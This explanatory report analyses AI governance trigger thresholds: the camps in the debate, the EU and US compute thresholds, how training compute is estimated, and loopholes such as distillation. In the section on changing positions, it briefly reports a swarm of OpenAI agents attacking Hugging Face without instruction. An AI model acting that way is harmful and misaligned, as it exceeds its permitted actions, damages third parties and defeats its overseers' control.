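# Trigger thresholds in AI governance: why camps that agree on testing and reporting disagree on when to restrict

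## What is a trigger threshold, and which camps argue over it?

A trigger threshold is a level, fixed in advance, at which a duty or restriction begins to apply to an AI model or its developer. Such thresholds appear in laws and in the policies AI companies publish about their own conduct. The level may be an amount of computing power, a model capability, or a probability of harm. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, though each law defines them in its own way.

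Suppose an outside laboratory tests such a model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Two people accept the result. One wants the government to block the release until the developer can show that criminals will not be able to use the model this way. The other wants the developer to publish the model so that the people who defend networks can find their own weak points before somebody else finds them with another model. Both would have the laboratory run the same test on the next model. A better test would not bring them closer, because they already agree on what the model can do and disagree about what the result should trigger.

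### The parts of a rule

A rule with a trigger threshold has five parts: what someone measures, the level that counts, who judges whether a model has reached it, what follows, and who can change the level. With a speed limit, for example, the police measure speed, the level is 60 miles an hour, an officer and then perhaps a court judges whether a driver exceeded it, a fine follows, and a public authority can change the limit. In AI governance, people dispute all five parts, often several at once.

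In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes a law with a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A qualified third party would have to test any model above the threshold for risks in four areas: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the model's release if it found the risks unacceptable.

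The proposal contains two thresholds. The compute level is a scrutiny threshold, one that triggers reporting, testing or audit, because crossing it leads to a test but doesn't limit release. The finding of unacceptable risk works as a restriction threshold, one that triggers a limit such as mandatory safeguards, no release, or a halt to training. Amodei gives no figure for the compute level and no scale for the risk. His list of elements also doesn't give anyone the job of changing either level later, so by default it would fall to Congress, which he says can take several years to act.

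Existing law sometimes combines scrutiny and restriction. Above a compute threshold, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models and report serious incidents, which are forms of scrutiny. It also requires safeguards, which include reducing the risks developers find and securing the model against theft and intrusion. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards has a more serious problem than one that files a form late.

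### Compute, capability, risk and red lines

A compute threshold is a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), counted over the whole of a model's training. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and an American executive order used 10^26. A company can easily calculate a model's training compute and can forecast it before training begins, which is not possible with any other measure of danger. But training compute indicates little about harm, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk. The paper recommends using it as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and never to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

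A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Developers mostly use this kind of threshold in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capabilities to promised safeguards. They check for the capability with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, but as Koessler and colleagues point out, the danger also depends on how many malicious people have access to the model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

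Risk thresholds close that gap by stating the harm itself, as a probability and a severity. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage. Risk is the right thing to regulate in principle, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI, since there is little history of failures to count. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then base its decisions mainly on those capabilities.

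The Frontier Model Forum also describes a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold. The developer identifies outcomes it considers intolerable, lists scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them, and tests whether the model uniquely enables any of those scenarios. Because the model must uniquely enable a scenario, one that tells an attacker only what a search engine would have told him does not cross the threshold, even if its answer looks alarming.

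A red line is a capability or behaviour that its proponents consider unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. The call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, is one example. Koessler and colleagues describe something similar in older industries, where some schemes set two risk thresholds. Risk between them is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, and risk above the upper one is unacceptable under any circumstances. A red line and a capability threshold may cover the same capability but differ in what happens when a model reaches it. In the earlier example of pathogen instructions, a capability threshold lets the developer go ahead after adding filters and restricting who has access, while a red line forbids going ahead even with those safeguards.

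### Three camps

*To slow down or not?*, a September 2026 survey of the American debate in The Straits Times, divides the participants into safety advocates, state interests and pragmatists. For thresholds, it is more useful to group them by when they think restriction should begin.

The halt camp wants to stop or cap the development of more powerful AI now. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Sanders, a senator from Vermont, has called for an immediate halt to advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, made much the same demand in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Their chief reason is that people may lose control of such systems. Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity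 at 10 to 20 percent. For anyone who accepts a figure like that and thinks the danger is close, the threshold for restriction has already been crossed, and it would be a mistake to wait for the next test result before acting.

Even a halt needs a threshold if it is ever to end. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. According to Public Radio East's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), it would last until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot overtake human control. Somebody would have to decide what evidence satisfies that condition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises the same problem in his reply to Sanders, "Pause to do what?", and adds that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely.

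The conditional camp would restrict development or release once a model reaches a defined level. Amodei, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung belong to this camp. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also belongs to it on his public statements. He told reporters that competition should never let capabilities get ahead of "alignment and monitoring" (alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want). The camp mainly argues that the size of the danger depends on how carefully companies build. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also wants legal speed limits to prevent full recursive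 self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

These two camps differ mostly in their judgement about engineering. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Amodei's strategy only makes sense if operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build. If he is right, a threshold that lifts restrictions once safeguards are in place offers false comfort, because the safeguards will not hold.

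The light-touch camp accepts disclosure, liability or rules on use but opposes limits on development, because it thinks courts and customers punish carelessness well enough. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, argues that companies already face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. He is content for them to slow down voluntarily. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies the chips that power AI systems, says that nobody should release an unsafe product but that new regulations to ensure this are "completely unnecessary".

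Two other groups reach the same position for different reasons. The first builds or defends open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone may download and run. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He told Public Radio East that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market, and he estimates that his own institute is about six months behind. The second group puts competition with China first. Trump, its loudest member, argues that the United States must not slow down and lose its lead.

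These reasons apply to some proposals more than others. A restriction threshold set above anything that exists today would leave Bellamy free to catch up, so his objection would be much weaker. But it would bind the American leaders first, which is what Trump objects to. Nearly everyone quoted so far also has something to gain. Huang sells chips, Bellamy's institute is behind, and Anthropic is ahead and considering a stock market listing.

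People also change their positions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about the risks of stronger ones. Until 2026 he supported little more than transparency laws. He now wants the pace to drop because AI has begun to speed up AI research, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face without any instruction to do so. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), from The Intrinsic Perspective, describes a larger shift. It recounts early alarm, then scepticism after regular use of the models, which wrote and thought badly, and it now calls for voters and their representatives to take control from the companies at once. Both positions changed with the evidence, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement is about facts.

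### Agreement without shared reasons

The camps still endorse some of the same tools. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access like an employee's. Altman welcomed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg declined to back an industry-wide slowdown but said that Meta already uses independent evaluators. Amodei says that even the White House has advocated similar steps, in an accord with the industry, although Trump has called the renewed safety concerns a "hoax". The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause also called for independently audited safety protocols.

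The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls arrangements of this kind incompletely theorized agreements, meaning that people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. One person wants to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature and another because it may yield a medicine, and they can vote for the same law. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, says that people who cannot agree on an abstraction move to something more particular, as when drivers who share no theory of punishment all accept a speed limit of 60.

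AI thresholds seem to reverse this pattern, since people agree on the general idea more easily than on the number. Sunstein describes this kind of agreement too. Legislators have often managed to create a regulatory agency only because they agreed that its rules should be "reasonable" or leave a margin of safety, and left the specifics to people who had no part in the bargain. Similarly, legislators can pass an AI bill that refers to "unacceptable risk" and leave whoever applies it to settle the dispute over what counts as unacceptable.

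Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They were addressing a different division, between scholars who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and those who worry about far more capable systems later. They argued that the two groups could work together on military AI or disinformation, each for its own reasons. They also warned that an agreement that sets aside the underlying dispute has unclear limits and might "suddenly break down" over some future question. One source of division they list is how probable a harm must be before it justifies far-reaching action, and they thought such differences might be hard to resolve.

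They propose tying the agreement to concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with a specific set of safety tests. This is a good way to avoid vague principles, but it helps less with thresholds, because a scheme can specify every test and still omit the score at which a product fails.

This report therefore tests the claim that the camps agree on instruments such as evaluations, compute reporting and audits, but disagree on the trigger, the level at which a model is not allowed to proceed. The disagreement could instead be about at least two other things. It could be about the consequence of crossing the threshold, if Sacks and Amodei would accept the same level so long as crossing it led only to a report. Or it could start earlier, with compulsion, since Huang and Sacks are happy for companies to be careful but object when a law requires it. Telling these explanations apart requires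 cases where the level stays the same and the consequence changes, or the reverse.

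## Why did Europe set its threshold at 10^25 operations and the United States at 10^26?

European negotiators wanted a threshold that would cover the strongest models already on sale, and in December 2023 they settled on 10^25 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26, which was probably more than any developer had yet reached, so it applied to the next generation of models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest models would cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about a year and a half.

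### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the model to predict what comes next, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

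training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one. The formula leaves out some operations, such as those that relate each token to the others in a long passage. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues came to 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula was only about 6 percent low. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only those parameters.

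Another way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the time they ran. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent of top speed, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is plausible, since large training runs usually last two to four months. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, because a large gap between them may mean a developer has misreported something.

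No reasonable error would move Llama across either line, but for a model close to a line, the result may depend on what the developer has to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method accurate to within 30 percent. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text with another model and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training a "teacher" model, a large model whose outputs a developer uses to train a smaller one.

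This last exclusion in the Commission's counting rules allows a workaround described in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick. A company could train a teacher model with more than 10^25 operations, never offer it in the EU, and sell only a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable and falls below the threshold. But the company could not rely on this, because the Commission can also classify a model by its capabilities.

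### How Europe arrived at 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI according to its use, for example in hiring or medical devices, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament wanted duties for everyone who develops such models. In November 2023, weeks before negotiations ended, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They wanted the law to cover applications, while model developers regulated themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany did not want regulation to hold back their young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

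A threshold gave both sides something. All general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, and only the most powerful would have heavier ones. In explaining the agreement in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Both models came from American-owned companies, which must have made the compromise easier for France and Germany to accept.

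Even GPT-4's place above the line was an estimate, because OpenAI had not published its training compute. Erben and colleagues cite a report that the company used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each of which can perform about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. If those chips ran for 90 days at 35 percent of top speed, they would perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If they ran for two months at 20 percent, the total would fall just short of 10^25.

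The law does not show how legislators derived the 10^25 figure. Erben and colleagues infer that they probably chose it to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, supports this reading by calling the figure an "initial threshold" that should change with technology and industry. Nobody seems to have found that models become dangerous at 10^25 operations, which is roughly the amount of compute used to train the leading models at the end of 2023.

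### What crossing the European line triggers

Above 10^25 operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act therefore classifies the model as having systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure.

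A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their use of chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main training run begins. The notification can therefore arrive before the model exists, when a regulator can learn how large the model will be but not what it can do.

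A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must prove that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not a reason to be exempt from them. A better argument is that the model is not among the most advanced.

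That argument becomes easier to make as a model ages. The Commission says "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level and expects the level to change as models improve. A model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 operations) could have been near the frontier in 2024 and well behind it two years later, while still being above the threshold. The right to contest therefore partly makes up for the fixed threshold becoming outdated, but only for one model at a time and only if the developer gathers the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

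Crossing the EU's 10^25 threshold does not by itself ban a model; blocking one takes a separate decision. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers cover every general-purpose model in the EU, including those below 10^25.

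### Two more thresholds in the 2025 guidelines

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. A small company would find it hard to tell whether its model fits that description, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a numerical threshold. A model is likely to count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

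Developers typically use about 10^23 operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The Commission explains that several of its earlier examples were trained with less than 10^23 operations, but that academic groups and other non-commercial organisations had built those models for research. It decided that they did not represent the models the law should cover.

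A model's generality still matters more than the number of operations used to train it. The rules don't cover a model that can only transcribe speech, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it, ten times the 10^23 threshold. In exceptional cases, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is covered because it can do many things well.

The other new threshold makes a company responsible for its modified version of somebody else's model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate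 its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach this level and says that the rule is mostly meant for future cases. Until more modifications do, almost no one who adapts a large open-weight model will have a developer's duties, however they change its behaviour. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model does reach this level takes on all the duties for such models.

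### How the United States used 10^26

Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recount in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. It did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

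The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, because officials worried that people could use them to design pathogens. These models are far smaller than general-purpose ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them, but applying 10^23 to all AI would have set the threshold too low for chatbots.

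The order did not explain the choice of 10^26. On the rough estimate above, GPT-4 used about a fifth of that, so companies could keep selling their existing models without reporting them, while the government would hear about larger ones in advance. Purpose explains much of the gap between the two thresholds, since the EU was writing duties for products on its market and the order was setting up an early warning.

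President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Pistillo and colleagues note that it was one of many orders he revoked, so the revocation is weak evidence of his view of the 10^26 threshold.

A week earlier, the Biden administration had used 10^26 operations as a threshold for restriction. The AI Diffusion Framework, a Commerce Department export rule, would have required a licence to send a model's weights to much of the world if the model was trained with 10^26 operations or more and its weights were not already public. The rule limited where the weights could go but left companies free to train and sell their models at home.

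The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked some friendly countries below others, but it did not argue that the compute threshold should have been higher or lower. This is weak evidence that what the threshold triggered mattered more than where it was set, because most of the rule concerned chip exports and the department rejected all of it. Neither measure survived, but several state and federal bills have reused the threshold.

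### What a factor of ten means for European firms

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which had an interest in where governments set the thresholds. He assumed that a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed. Each chip then performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.47 million chip-hours and cost $6.9 million. He added 50 percent for failures and bugs, which brought the cost to about $10 million at the European threshold and $104 million at the American one.

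These estimates are low because Clark assumed that developers use a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Erben and colleagues describe the slower 16-bit format as the industry standard, at least among developers that publish their methods. Using that format would roughly double both costs, but the ratio between them, which Clark's argument depends on, would stay the same. He wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral was one of the latter, with its recent Mistral Large model, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected.

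He seems to have been right about Mistral. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide to the Commission's guidelines, lists the successor model, Mistral Large 2, among those above 10^25, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, so under the compute formula it would cross 10^25 after about 13.6 trillion training tokens, a normal amount for a large model in 2024. It would need about 136 trillion to cross the American threshold of 10^26, nearly four times the largest training set in the Commission's worked examples, so for this company at least, the factor of ten determined whether the heavier duties applied.

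His wider prediction also holds up, as far as anyone can tell. The Commission had named two models in December 2023. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 that it believed were above 10^25. Far fewer had reached 10^26. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, was above 10^26, with few others near it at the time. Both totals have surely grown since then, but it is hard to establish by how much because the leading developers rarely publish parameter counts or the amount of training data.

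Forecasts of how many models will exceed the threshold vary too widely to help much. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates across those dates ranged from 25 to 2,007. A regulator could handle 25 models with a modest team of specialists but could not examine 2,007 carefully, and it has to hire its staff before it knows which figure is closer.

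### Has Europe changed its number?

Europe has not changed its threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, still showed that figure in late November 2026, with no amendment marked. The page reproduces the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had amended other parts of the Act. The Commission can amend the figure itself, so the delay is not due to a need for new legislation.

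The closest thing to a formal review of the threshold is a study by Erben and colleagues, which the Commission's research service published in 2025 with a note that it does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the regulator could not examine them all properly. They would use compute to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would reconsider the threshold twice a year.

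More efficient training methods are a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it, because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Erben and colleagues accept this, but they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since that would also cover many older models. Their proposal would raise Europe's threshold to 10^26, which the United States adopted in 2023 and then abandoned. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2.

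## Is training compute a good enough sign of danger?

Training compute is good enough for deciding which new models to test but too crude for deciding which to restrict, and its leading defenders agree. They and their critics disagree about how long it will stay useful even for choosing what to test, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of less training.

### The case for compute

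Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest defence of training compute as a sign of danger in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They start from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have measured between training compute and a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text). More compute lowers the loss, a lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm, either through misuse or because more people depend on it when it fails. None of these links is exact, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

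Supporters of compute thresholds defend them on practical grounds. Developers know how much compute they will use before training starts, so a regulator can require them to protect the model against theft during training. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without losing the ability being tested, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can check how much computation a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts most startups and universities.

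Like Koessler's paper on risk thresholds, they support using compute only as an "initial filter". They argue that a cruder measure should trigger a lighter duty. Crossing a compute threshold can oblige a developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, but the test results should then decide which safeguards the developer needs. They would allow a few precautions from the start, such as strong security, as long as the developer can drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, carries out a full risk assessment only after finding that a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

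This is a defence of scrutiny thresholds, and Heim and Koessler think the American order of 2023 and the EU's AI Act mostly met their condition. Their one reservation is about the Act's duty to reduce risks. They want its codes of practice to tie particular safeguards to test results rather than to compute alone.

### Does more compute mean more danger?

The main criticism of compute thresholds comes from Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, and from Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing for policymakers. The two are not independent, because Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, and the briefing summarises much of her essay. Cohere also has a stake in the issue because it builds multilingual models, which need more compute as they cover more languages.

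Hooker argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters. Hooker credits cleaner data, better fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected examples) and new designs, none of which needs much extra compute.

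But she compares models by parameter count, and compute also depends on how much text a model learns from. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, while training one with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens takes slightly less, 6 × 10^23. A small model may therefore have used as much training compute as a large one. She also compares newer small models with older large ones. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, the AI policy newsletter Transformer's reply to the critics, points out that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

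Training compute ranks models from the same year fairly well, but it works badly across years. A regulator can therefore use it to judge where a new danger will probably appear first, but not who else will have the same capability three years later. Transformer defends compute thresholds only for that first appearance and leaves open what to do afterwards.

Hooker also objects that nobody has justified the 10^25 or 10^26 thresholds scientifically. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but governments need to know when a model will be able to do something specific, such as help design a pathogen. Researchers can predict progress in code generation across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities improve erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 models. She is right about the two figures, but if nobody can predict where danger begins, that is also a reason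 to test the largest models, which is all Heim and Koessler ask for.

Cohere adds that capability is not the same as risk. It compares judging a model by its compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, when the same wattage could power a refrigerator or flow through a dangling live wire. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in danger if only one has had safety training. This is a strong objection to banning models above a certain amount of compute, but a much weaker one to a rule that only requires testing them, because a test can show the difference.

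In 2024, Hooker and Cohere both objected that the thresholds covered almost no existing models and so ignored present harms. That objection has become less convincing, because by 2025 Europe's advisers were worried that its threshold covered too many models.

### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Just over a month later, the compute needed would also fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25, even if no one tried to evade it.

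Computation also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and they put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. After 2.1 years, the developer in this example would need a tenth of the computation at half the price, so the model's cost would fall from about $70 million to about $3.5 million. Many more companies could then afford to build it.

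DeepSeek's V3 model roughly fits this rate. The Chinese company released V3 in December 2024 and reported that it used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the European threshold and less than a sixth of the 2.1 × 10^25 estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. A threefold yearly gain would predict a nearly sevenfold reduction in compute over that period. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed on par with OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. One pair of models, with an estimate for one and a company's own figures for the other, can't establish a trend, but it shows that a model trained with far less compute than Europe's threshold can match the models the threshold was originally meant to cover.

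A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but then it would cover startups and academics who can't easily afford to comply. If it raised the threshold to keep its workload manageable, models with the dangerous capability would fall below the threshold sooner. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. If society adapts, for example because defenders use the same models to repair their software, a dangerous capability may be much less dangerous three years later.

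### How many models will cross each threshold?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations in training (median 165), and between 45 and 148 will have used more than 10^26 (median 81). They projected how much compute developers will spend on training each year, divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold.

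These counts include models that developers may keep off the European market, so fewer will be subject to legal duties. The method also assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute between training and running models as they have in the past. If they shift more of it to running models, the counts would be too high.

Kumar and Manning also found that the number of new models above each threshold grows every year. If the largest training run uses 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 covers every model within a factor of ten of it. Once the largest run reaches 10^27, the same threshold covers every model within a factor of 100. Far more developers can afford a medium-sized run than a record one, so the models added by this wider range outnumber those near the top.

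A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would instead have risen from 10^25 to 10^26, and would still cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, close to the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want Europe to supervise.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but the level of danger at which a model is covered can shift. If one company trained a model with ten times more compute than any before it, most of its rivals' models would immediately drop out of coverage, though none of them would have become safer.

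### Loopholes and repairs

Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold even when no one intends it, but a developer can also choose methods that keep its training compute low. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe four such methods in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* and propose a fix for each.

| Technique | What it can save | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | The cost of training a new model from scratch | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
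| Reusing a model, for example as a teacher | Up to about 90% of training compute | Cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for students |
| Adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76% of training compute | Halve the threshold, or cut it to a fifth to be cautious |
| More computation when the model answers | About 99% of training compute, and more in mathematics and coding | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

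The 15 percent figure has a derivation, which is rare for a threshold in this field. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, from retraining in disguise. They looked for the smallest increase in compute that reliably improves a model. Measurements of loss vary by about 1 percent, so an improvement needs to be about 2 percent before anyone can be confident that it is real. In the scaling law they use, loss falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so the required increase is:

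0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15. Under their rule, a developer could still train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune it with another 1.3 × 10^25, and stay officially below 10^26 although the true total is above it. European law already counts fine-tuning by the original developer. For companies that modify someone else's model, the European Commission later set the threshold at a third of the original compute, more than twice what Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

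#### Distillation

Distillation is the teacher-and-student method that Harned described as a possible way around Europe's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the teacher doesn't need to be above the threshold. A company could distil a model that is below it and get a model as capable as a larger one that would have crossed the threshold.

The amount of compute that distillation saves is uncertain. In one experiment cited by Pistillo and Villalobos, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's models, used about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of the model it learned from. Pistillo and Villalobos use a factor of ten, which would put Europe's threshold for distilled models at 10^24 FLOP. They counted fewer than 40 organisations above that level at the end of 2024,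 but warn that the number could grow quickly because distillation takes little compute.

Their other proposed fix, covering every student model of a large teacher, would include some very weak models. It would also be hard to apply when the teacher belongs to another company, because the student's developer may be unable to find out how much compute the teacher's training took.

#### Computation after training

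A trained model can do better if it works through a problem in steps, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. Heim and Koessler expected that improvements made after training would not let a model skip several generations and match models trained with vastly more compute. Results collected by Pistillo and Villalobos put this in doubt for mathematics and coding. On one coding benchmark, using a thousand times more compute to answer improved performance by more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would. For most other tasks, they estimate that the benefit levels off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in training compute.

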